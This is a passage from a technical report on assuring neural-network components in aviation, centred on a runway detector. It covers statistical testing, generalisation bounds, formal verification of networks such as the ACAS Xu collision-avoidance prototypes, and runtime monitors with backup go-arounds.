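where n is the number of images, m is the number from each approach and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two images from the same approach. If 50,000 images come from 500 approaches and ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 990 independent images.

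Counting whole landings would be safer, though these can also resemble one another if they share an airport, a season or a camera. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the assessor suspects that tests are not independent. In some of its scenarios, a record without failures gives less confidence than a record with a few, because repeating nearly the same easy test would also produce a perfect record. Salako and Zhao also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence has no reason to do operational testing, since even favourable results will eventually lower that confidence.

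### Matching the test to the operational design domain

A test measures the failure rate for its own mix of conditions. Suppose the detector fails on one approach in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 100 when the sun is low ahead. If low sun makes up 1% of the test approaches, the measured rate is about one in 5,000. An airline that lands mostly in the early evening might meet low sun on 10% of its approaches, and the same detector would then fail on about one in 900. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software in general, noting that its reliability can differ greatly between users.

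The developer therefore needs to know both the limits of the operational design domain and how often each condition occurs within it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives an example of such limits in a runway-detection experiment. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies within 4 degrees of the centre line. It may roll or yaw by up to 10 degrees either way and pitch down by up to 8 degrees. A developer who drew test images evenly from these ranges would get far more steep, crooked approaches than airline pilots fly. These images would help reveal weaknesses, but the error rate would apply to airline service only after the developer had weighted each image by how common its conditions are. The six ranges also do not cover weather, lighting or the state of the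 runway.

EASA's MLEAP project looked for methods an applicant could use to check whether a data set covers its domain. In *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report from May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues list more than fifteen factors that affect the answer. They tried existing methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions. No method they tested could isolate even some of the factors. They call the methods' output "fuzzy" and say it needs rigorous expert analysis. Results were encouraging for images and tables of numbers but not helpful for speech.

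They recommend that developers use the domain definition to decide which data to collect, and then use the trained model's errors to find where the data are thin. This is sensible engineering, but it leaves the regulator without a threshold. An applicant can show that it looked for gaps and filled the ones it found, but an expert must then judge whether that was enough.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

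Generalisation bounds are meant to replace some of this judgement with mathematics. A simple one applies to any collection of H possible models. If a developer draws n independent examples from the conditions of service, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the collection satisfies

true error ≤ measured error + √[ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ].

The bound is easy to use when developers test a finished network on images they have never used before, because there is only one model, so H is 1 and ln H is 0. With 50,000 independent images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0055, or 0.55 percentage points. A network that was wrong on 0.2% of the test images is therefore wrong on at most 0.75% in service, with 95% confidence. If the images are equivalent to only 990 independent ones, the margin grows to almost four percentage points.

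Developers would also like a guarantee from the training data, which they have in much larger quantities. But training chose this network because it did well on those images, so H must count every network that training could have produced. A network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, is one of 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and ln H is about 5.5 million. With 50,000 images the margin is 7.4, or 740 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful, since an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take 28 billion independent images.

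The bound is this loose because it covers the worst network in the collection, including networks that memorise every training image but do no better than chance on others. In practice, training tends to find much better networks, but nobody has a complete theory of why. Researchers have devised finer bounds that replace the raw count with some measure of how complex the trained network is. Galibert and colleagues tested several of these bounds, which gave precise margins for moderately sized networks but inconclusive results for deep ones. They also warn that, with some measures based on the size of the weights, networks with better scores generalise worse.

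Even a tight bound would be only a small part of the case. It would not protect against a mismatch with the operational design domain. It would also limit only the average error, and Galibert and colleagues stress that an accuracy of 95% means little until someone has examined how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed.

### Guarantees on individual outputs

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses conformal prediction to add a margin to the box a network draws around a runway. The method needs no theory of how the network works. The developers take calibration images that they did not use for training and measure how much they would have to enlarge each box to contain the whole runway. To cover the runway 95% of the time, they choose an enlargement that was sufficient on slightly more than 95% of those images and apply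 it to every new box. The guarantee holds on average, provided the new images are statistically interchangeable with the calibration images.

That condition is hard to meet for images from one approach, because they resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration set. Developers also need at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples to guarantee a miss rate of α, so a rate of one in 100,000 requires 99,999 examples. With only that minimum, the worst error in the set would determine the margin, and the enlarged box might be too big to guide a landing.

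*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that estimates the position of points on the runway and how uncertain each estimate is. Its uncertainty estimates were well calibrated, which means that the errors were about as large as the network predicted. Good calibration on typical images does not establish how often large errors occur, because some have a different cause from ordinary errors. From a few thousand images, an assessor might find that sideways errors fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of two metres, and calculate that an error beyond ten metres would occur about once in 1.7 million images. That calculation leaves out errors such as mistaking a taxiway for the runway, whose frequency has to be measured separately.

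### Robustness tests and simulation

Developers test robustness by disturbing an image and checking the answer, which lets them run more tests with a limited supply of real images. MLEAP found that engineers can mostly verify robustness only near a given input. If the detector's answer hardly changes when an image becomes 5% brighter, that is little evidence of how it will handle a different image. Sampling cannot cover all the images in between, since a grey image 512 pixels square with 256 shades has about 10⁶³¹⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining statistical tests with formal methods, which use mathematics to cover every input in a small region. They would consider relying on field trials and benchmarks alone only for applications of low criticality.

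Simulation goes further and generates the whole scene. Its appeal is the amount of testing it allows. According to Zhao and colleagues, by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 20 million miles autonomously on roads and more than ten billion in simulation. A maker could simulate 300,000 runway approaches in days. If none produced an error, the calculation at the start of this section would support an upper limit on the error rate of one in 100,000 simulated landings.

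To apply that figure to real landings, the maker has to show that the simulator includes everything that matters. Suppose one real landing in 1,000 involves a kind of sun glare off a wet runway that the simulator does not reproduce, and the network makes an error on half of those landings. The real error rate is then at least one in 2,000, even if the network made no errors in millions of simulated landings.

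The maker can check the simulator by flying real approaches, recreating each one in simulation and comparing the network's answers. If the answers agree in all 2,000 pairs, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that they differ on fewer than about one approach in 670. The real error rate could therefore still be 150 times the daylight limit. Lowering the bound on disagreement to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 real approaches, the number the maker was hoping to avoid. Methods that concentrate simulation on rare and dangerous scenarios reduce the computing time but not the number of real approaches needed, and Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically require an already validated simulator.

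Some questions can be answered only by simulation. If a pilot takes over because the detector seems to be drifting left, and the aircraft lands safely, nobody observes what would have happened if the pilot had not taken over. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts of self-driving cars reconstruct the missing outcome from recorded data. They caution that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive.

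Zhao and colleagues give simulation a more modest role, as one source of the prior confidence that an assessor brings to real trials. A failure-free simulated record can raise that confidence somewhat, depending on how much the assessor trusts the simulator. A simulated failure is easier to use because the maker can check it directly, by flying the same approach at the same airport and time of day to see whether the network makes the same mistake with the real camera.

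## Evidence from mathematical proof

No matter how many approaches the maker of the runway detector flies or simulates, the next image may differ from all the images tested. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Regulators already accept proofs as evidence for ordinary software. Researchers have spent about a decade extending them to neural networks, often using a collision-avoidance system as their test case.

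### Proof for ordinary software and DO-333

The four MC/DC tests of the detector's release rule would not reveal that a programmer had written "exactly one" instead of "at least one". To prove the code correct, an engineer writes the requirement as a logical formula and uses a program to search for any inputs on which the code and the formula give different results. Here the program would find the case where the satellite and the pilot both agree.

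Testing all eight combinations would find the same error. Proof becomes more useful when the inputs are numbers. Two 32-bit coordinates have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to test one by one, but an algebraic argument about the distance between the coordinates can hold for every combination.

A mathematical proof establishes that a description of the program satisfies a formula under stated assumptions. It supports correctness, one of the three Overarching Properties, but it can't show that the formula expresses what the aircraft needs.

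DO-333, the DO-178C supplement on formal methods, lets an applicant meet some of the standard's verification objectives by formal analysis instead of reviews or tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the applicant must justify every assumption. The analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. An applicant who relies on a tool's answer without checking it in another way must also qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for this use.

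Engineers measure structural coverage by running tests, so replacing tests with proofs would remove that check. DO-333 therefore requires evidence that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or dead code. If the proof is about source code, the applicant must also show that the compiled program preserves the proven property. Some tests on the flight computer remain compulsory because the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware. The method is practical within these limits. Airbus replaced some tests of individual routines with proofs for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

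### The ACAS Xu table and its 45 networks

Large airliners must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how the designers of ACAS X derived its alerting logic. They modelled encounters as a decision problem under uncertainty and calculated which advisories would best reduce collisions without causing too many unnecessary alerts.

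ACAS Xu, the variant for uncrewed aircraft, gives advisories to turn. Its developers stored the results in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a range of times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

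Each network has 300 neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

These networks were research prototypes. The industry standards for the airliner version of ACAS X (2018) and for ACAS Xu (2020) use tables, and Werner and colleagues still described ACAS X in 2025 as relying on precalculated data. The designers computed these tables by solving a model that people had written, and an engineer can look up any entry. Accepting the tables is therefore not a precedent for accepting a network's weights, even though the FAA's roadmap attributes the system's "weighted risk models" to machine learning.

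Compression also loses information, as Werner and colleagues point out, so a network may disagree with the table it replaces. Even so, ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case for proof. It has two advantages that the runway detector lacks: its inputs are physical quantities with known ranges, and the table gives a correct answer for every situation it lists.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

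The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative sum with zero. For any given set of neurons with positive sums, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods can determine its possible outputs. But each neuron's sum can be positive or not, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

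A network with one input x and two neurons is enough to illustrate the main techniques:

a = max(0, x + 1)

b = max(0, x)

y = a − b

Suppose x is the runway's sideways offset in the image, on a scale from −1 to 1, and y is a steering correction in degrees. The maker wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method calculates the range of each neuron separately. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does a, while b lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the extremes gives

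−1 ≤ y ≤ 2.

This bound is valid but too loose to settle the question. It allows a = 2 and b = 0 together, which cannot happen because a is 2 only when x is 1, and b is then also 1.

A verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases. The first neuron needs no split, because x + 1 is never negative here and so a is always x + 1. The second neuron has two cases:

- If x ≤ 0, then b = 0 and y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
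- If x ≥ 0, then b = x and y = (x + 1) − x = 1.

So y lies between 0 and 1 for every x in the range, and the property holds. If the limit had been 0.9, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.5, which anyone could check by running the network.

Modern verifiers try to avoid splitting by enclosing each uncertain neuron between two straight lines. On this interval, b is at least x and at most (x + 1)/2. Substituting these limits into y = x + 1 − b gives

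(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1,

which again puts y between 0 and 1. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer, so the verifier splits neurons where the bounds remain too loose.

### What Reluplex proved, refuted and left undecided

Reluplex adapts the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear constraints. It temporarily lets a neuron's output be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. In the experiments, it split a neuron into cases only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the states of the rest. They gave five general-purpose solvers four hours for each of eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks. The best solver completed three, while Reluplex completed all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

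They then checked ten safety properties, some on a single network and some on many.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | 84 | 0 | 0 |
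| 5. With an intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advisories in three other regions | 1 each | 3 | 0 | 0 |

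Checking the first property took about 110 hours, and four networks still timed out. In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and left five undecided.

Reluplex refuted property 8 by finding an input on which the network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy that had appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain that network, which would void any proofs about it but not those about the other 44.

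The 35 failures of property 2 did not lead to such a correction. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers reported that this behaviour had been judged acceptable. That judgement may be right, because a property can be stricter than safety requires. But a manufacturer that drops a property whenever a verifier refutes it could pass any verification, so a regulator would need to see the reason for each change.

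### Network sizes and results in 2025 and 2026

Reluplex has had many successors. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images. Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools.

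The 2026 contest had 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks because it included the first four properties for all 45 networks. Three tools settled every query within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving 139 and refuting 47. Some of these queries had originally taken days.

| Task | Parameters per network | Queries settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
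| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | 500,000–68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Difficult cases from networks trained to be provable | Not listed | 38 of 60 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. This figure is a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on an arbitrary network, because participants vote on which tasks belong to the main track, and the people who propose tasks choose the properties, sometimes after removing the easy ones.

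The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a query is. The network that generates vehicle images has only five inputs in these queries, while those that classify small photographs have 3,072. Some queries for the largest network allow only one pixel to change, and others allow all of them to.

Of these tasks, estimating component life is the closest to a practical aviation product. Collins Aerospace, which had studied formal methods for learning assurance with EASA, supplied networks that estimate a component's remaining life from sensor readings. The tools checked whether small changes in the readings alter the estimate too much, whether the estimate moves in the right direction, and whether it stays within an expected range. Engineers can state all three properties in numbers. In its roadmap, the FAA scheduled an assessment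 of numerical methods for analysing AI systems for the second quarter of 2026. That assessment would help establish how much credit such proofs should receive.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

The ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at a time, but an encounter involves a sequence of them. Each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the network's next inputs. A closed-loop proof covers the network and the aircraft's motion together. One method calculates the set of positions the aircraft could reach after one advisory, uses that set as the next input, and repeats. The set must include every possible position, so the verifier usually makes it slightly too large, and the excess grows with each step.

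In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the early ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop by working backwards from collisions. They found encounters that ended in a collision even under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors, immediate compliance with advisories and an intruder flying straight. The prototype was therefore unsafe even though properties of its individual advisories had been proved. This result applies only to the compressed prototype, not to the table or the standardised systems.

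Engineers can also prove safety without step-by-step calculation by constructing a certificate, a function that marks certain states of the system as safe. They prove that every marked state respects the safety limits and that the controller never takes the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. A system that starts in a marked state will remain safe for as long as the model of its motion is accurate. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all twelve queries of this kind, proving six and refuting six. The networks had at most about 4,000 parameters, and the systems had two to six state variables.

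A closed-loop proof assumes a model of how the aircraft moves. Ladner and colleagues also include a task on the stability of a simulated drone, in which a small neural network approximates the drone's physics. A proof about this simulated drone applies to a real one only if the approximation error is small enough. A closed-loop proof for the runway detector would also need a mathematical description of how the camera image changes as the aircraft moves.

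### A runway has no formula

For ACAS Xu, an engineer can express "the intruder is near and directly ahead" as a range for each input. The corresponding condition for the detector is "the image contains a runway whose centre line is three metres to the left", but its input is a grey image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 brightness values. Nobody can write a formula that is true of those values exactly when the image shows such a runway. A maker who had such a formula would probably not need a neural network. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) lists the validation of intent and of requirements derived from data among the open research questions.

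One solution is to connect the network to a second network that generates its input images. The competition includes such a system for steering an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the environment. The controller calculates a steering command from that image. The combined network has only four inputs, so a verifier can check the command over a range of positions without a formula for what a taxiway looks like.

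In the similar task with vehicle images, the tools check whether the distance a network estimates from the generated image stays close to the requested one, for small ranges of distance and surroundings. The best tools proved this in 8 of 21 cases, disproved it in 12 and left one undecided.

This method replaces the specification problem with the question of whether the generator is realistic. The maker would have to check the generator against real flights, as with a simulator. This is still progress, because engineers can measure how well the generator matches the camera, but they have no formula for a runway.

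The maker could also prove properties without reference to an actual runway, such as that the four reported corners always form a shape that a runway could have from the aircraft's height. Ordinary software acting as a monitor could also enforce such a limit. These properties would rule out some absurd outputs, but the system could still report the corners of a taxiway with similar proportions.

### Small changes around known images

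Researchers often avoid the specification problem by proving local robustness. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it assigns the same label to every input x′ that satisfies

max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ,

where i runs over the individual inputs. For an image, no pixel may change by more than δ. The detector outputs a position rather than a label, so its maker might prove that the position moves by less than one metre. If the position in the original image was within nine metres of the truth, all the altered images would then meet the ten-metre limit.

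This proof covers far more images than testing could. If each pixel may become up to two levels brighter or darker, one 512-by-512 image has about 10¹⁸³⁰⁰⁰ variants. But all of them look almost the same as the original, and none shows the runway under snow. The proof also does not show that the network's original answer was right. If the network has marked a taxiway as the runway, local robustness means that it will keep doing so when the brightness changes slightly.

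Some tasks in the competition use more realistic changes. One moves a camera through a detailed three-dimensional map of a room and checks whether a network still recognises an object. The camera moves by tiny amounts, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels that far in about 0.14 millionths of a second. Another task checks whether a simplified object detector still finds the same object under small pixel changes, but its images measure only 52 by 52 pixels.

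Many small regions could be joined to cover the operational design domain. For the taxiing system, dividing each of its four inputs into 100 steps gives 100 million regions. At one second each, checking them would take one computer about three years, or 1,200 computers about a day. Dividing the six position and attitude ranges in the runway-detection experiment described earlier in the same way would give a trillion regions, which would take the same 1,200 computers 26 years. These figures are rough because verifiers can use larger regions where the network behaves simply, but the work grows quickly with each added condition.

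Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that it would classify 66.0% correctly under any pixel changes of up to two levels out of 255. For changes of up to eight levels, the figures for a network with the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly, so a maker would have to decide whether a stronger guarantee justified more frequent errors.

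### Real numbers and the flight computer

The two-neuron example used exact arithmetic, but flight computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two processors that add the same neuron inputs in a different order can therefore produce slightly different outputs, and a property that holds by a narrow margin in exact arithmetic may fail on one of them.

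Verifiers also round their own calculations. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. They checked the accumulated error after every 5,000 main steps and recalculated the equations if it exceeded one in a million. They acknowledge that these precautions do not guarantee soundness.

The competition has had the same problem. Its organisers once accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's inputs must satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output meets the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the reference calculation used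 to check these outputs also rounds its results.

The detector's maker can allow for rounding by proving a stricter property. If a separate analysis shows that rounding on the flight computer moves the reported position by at most 0.1 metres, the maker can prove an error limit of 9.9 metres in exact arithmetic and claim ten in flight. This does not work if the maker rounds the network's weights to 8 bits after verifying it, because that change may be much larger. The proof should then be about the 8-bit network that flies. Some verifiers also account for their own rounding. PyRAT's developers claim that it has floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor, but graphics processors provide much of the speed on large networks.

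Verifiers can also contain programming errors. In the 2026 main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. An applicant who wanted credit under DO-333 for Vibecheck's proofs would still have to qualify the tool, and a good competition result would be only part of the evidence needed.

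SobolBox shows why DO-333 requires soundness. It searches for violations of a property by sampling and optimisation, and if it finds none, it may report that the property holds. Its developer describes these positive results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox reported that 115 ACAS Xu properties held, with no recorded errors, but two of its answers about the generated vehicle images were incorrect.

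Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a reviewer has no comparable way to check a verifier's bare report that a property holds. Some researchers are therefore developing verifiers that output each proof in a form a separate program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. An applicant could then concentrate on qualifying the checking program, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

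## Protection by monitors and backup systems

Nobody can write a formula for how a runway looks in a camera image, so a neural network has to learn it. But surveyors have measured the position of every runway, so ordinary software can compare that position with the one the network reports and break off the landing if they differ too much. If this check and the go-around that follows are dependable enough, the network needs less assurance, because its errors no longer endanger the aircraft.

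Collins Aerospace's 2020 slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, accept that the learned part "may still contain surprises" and rely on the surrounding design to keep them from affecting safety. In terms of the Overarching Properties, the maker cannot show innocuity for the weights, so it shows innocuity for the whole system. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this approach the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems.

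### The parts of a runtime assurance system

Engineers call this design runtime assurance. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the 1998 "simplex" architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller protects a system from a more capable but less trusted one. The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a standard practice, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), lists five parts.

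| Part | Task | In the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job without full assurance | The network that locates the runway |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted parts use them | Rejects a satellite position that jumps 300 metres in a second |
| Safety monitor | Looks for signs that the system will leave its safe limits | Compares the network's runway with satellite position and terrain data |
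| Switch | Passes on one source of commands at a time | Connects the autopilot to landing guidance or to the go-around function |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe when the monitor selects it | Climbs away on a path clear of terrain |

The designer sets two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe behaviour, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole system. The monitor acts at the inner limit, which must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch to the backup and recover before the outer limit is crossed.

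The system protects the aircraft only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. ASTM calls this overlap coverage and requires the designer to keep operation within it. Suppose the backup is a go-around and an airliner is descending at 3.5 metres per second. If the system takes two seconds to react and the aircraft needs another ten metres to stop descending, it loses 17 metres before it climbs. An alarm in the last five seconds before touchdown therefore comes too late to keep the wheels off the ground. If the aircraft is over grass by then, the go-around is no longer a safe backup.

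ASTM wrote the standard for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit some aspects of crewed ones. It also tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design of the complex function.

### What has flown

The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on US Air Force F-16s, protects aircraft from human error. It leaves the pilot in control until it predicts an imminent impact, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot is the complex function here, and the system contains no machine learning.

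*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a newer method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Five flights covered 14 scenarios with limits on acceleration, altitude and where the aircraft could fly. The aircraft stayed within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. The software calculates whether a backup manoeuvre would still keep the aircraft safe, and mixes more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the margin shrinks. Mixing commands would not suit the runway detector, because a mixture of a landing and a go-around is not a safe manoeuvre.

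The trial showed that the method can work on a full-size aircraft, but there the method supervised a human pilot rather than a neural network. Fourteen successes are also weak statistical evidence. Even if they were a random sample of the situations that matter, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 19%.

Learned functions have flown under similar protection. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, whose controller uses a neural network to learn how the real aircraft differs from its mathematical model, with a human safety pilot as the backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft back into formation. Conventional software would enforce a boundary and prevent collisions,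 and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. In separate flights, a scripted controller would replace the network so that engineers could test the protection without waiting for the network to make a mistake.

### Setting the monitor's threshold

The detector's monitor calculates the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway twice, once from the network's output and once from the aircraft's satellite-derived position and the runway's surveyed location. If the two distances differ by more than a threshold, the monitor commands a go-around. It also checks that the height implied by the network's output agrees with the radio altimeter and the terrain data.

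Suppose the errors in the network's estimate and the satellite position follow bell curves, with standard deviations of two metres and one metre respectively. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that each persists throughout an approach, so an approach counts as one comparison. The standard deviation of the difference between them is then √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 metres. The table shows how often the monitor raises a false alarm on an ordinary approach and how often it misses a network error of exactly ten metres.

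| Threshold | False alarms | Missed ten-metre errors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 metres | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 44 |
| 7 metres | 1 in 570 | 1 in 740 |
| 6 metres | 1 in 137 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 5.25 metres | 1 in 53 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

ASTM asks designers to choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate but gives no figure. False alarms are a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because a go-around near the ground carries some risk. Let p be the probability of a dangerous network error on a landing, m the probability that the monitor misses it, f the probability of a false alarm, and g the probability that a go-around ends in catastrophe. If every missed error in fog is catastrophic, the risk per landing is approximately

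R = pm + [p(1 − m) + f]g.

With the lowest threshold in the table, m is 10⁻⁶ and f is 0.019. If p is 10⁻³ and g is 10⁻⁷, missed errors contribute one catastrophe in a billion landings, which meets the limit for fog. The go-arounds contribute two in a billion, nearly all from false alarms. An airline with 150,000 such landings a year would also make about 2,800 needless go-arounds.

On paper, better equipment helps more than a better threshold. Halving both standard deviations and setting the threshold at seven metres brings both error rates below one in a billion. But these figures depend on the far tails of the bell curve, where it may be badly wrong. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Airbus researchers, found that a distribution with heavier tails best described how far networks misplaced points in a general image collection.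 The causes it lists include hidden objects, ambiguous images and careless labels. With heavier tails, false alarms would be more common than the table shows, and large satellite errors could hide more of the network's mistakes.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

Multiplying p by m assumes the same independence as the maker's original safety argument. Suppose 1% of landings are at airports in deep valleys, where mountains cast shadows across the runway and block or reflect satellite signals. There, the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 20, and the monitor misses one error in 20. Elsewhere, both rates are one in 2,000.

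Averaged over all approaches, each figure is about one in 1,000. The real rate of undetected errors is about one in 40,000 landings, far higher than the one in a million that an analyst would predict by multiplying the averages. Almost all the undetected errors happen in the valleys, although the network and the monitor fail independently within each group of airports.

A single cause can also directly produce errors in both the network and the monitor. Klushyn and colleagues calculate the aircraft's position from known coordinates of points on the runway. Suppose an airport has moved its landing threshold further along the pavement, but the database still contains the old one. If the network marks the start of the pavement, its output will match the monitor's, and both will give the wrong touchdown point. A shared clock, computer or power supply can also make both fail together.

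If β is the share of dangerous network errors that occur in conditions that also defeat the monitor, the rate of undetected errors becomes

p[β + (1 − β)m].

In the table, p stays at one in 1,000. The monitor otherwise misses one error in 100 in daylight, as in the maker's original safety argument, and one in a million in fog.

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Undetected errors in daylight | Undetected errors in fog |
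|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 9.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A common cause behind 1% of the errors doubles the daylight rate but multiplies the rate in fog by 10,000. To show by observation that β is below one in a million, the maker would need to record three million dangerous network errors, all caught by the monitor. At one error per 1,000 landings, that would take three billion landings, as many as testing the detector without a monitor would take. The safety case for landing in fog therefore has to rest on engineering reasons why the detector and monitor cannot fail together, such as separate sensors, computers and sources of data.

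### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also examine the image or the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares three kinds of monitor on a runway-detection task. The first uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it is within the permitted approach cone. The second checks for images unlike the training images by measuring their brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. The third checks for internal network values outside the ranges recorded during correct detections.

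The first check, on the aircraft's position, is conventional software that engineers can verify, but it does not examine the camera images. The researchers altered 2,212 test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. None of the 33,180 resulting images could trigger the position check, because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

The designers of the image check choose its false-alarm rate. If they set each of the four ranges to exclude the most extreme 1% of ordinary images, and few images fall outside more than one range, the check will reject almost 4% of ordinary images. Suppose it rejects 4% of ordinary approaches and 80% of those on which the network makes a dangerous error. In 100,000 approaches with 100 dangerous errors, it would catch 80 of the errors and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

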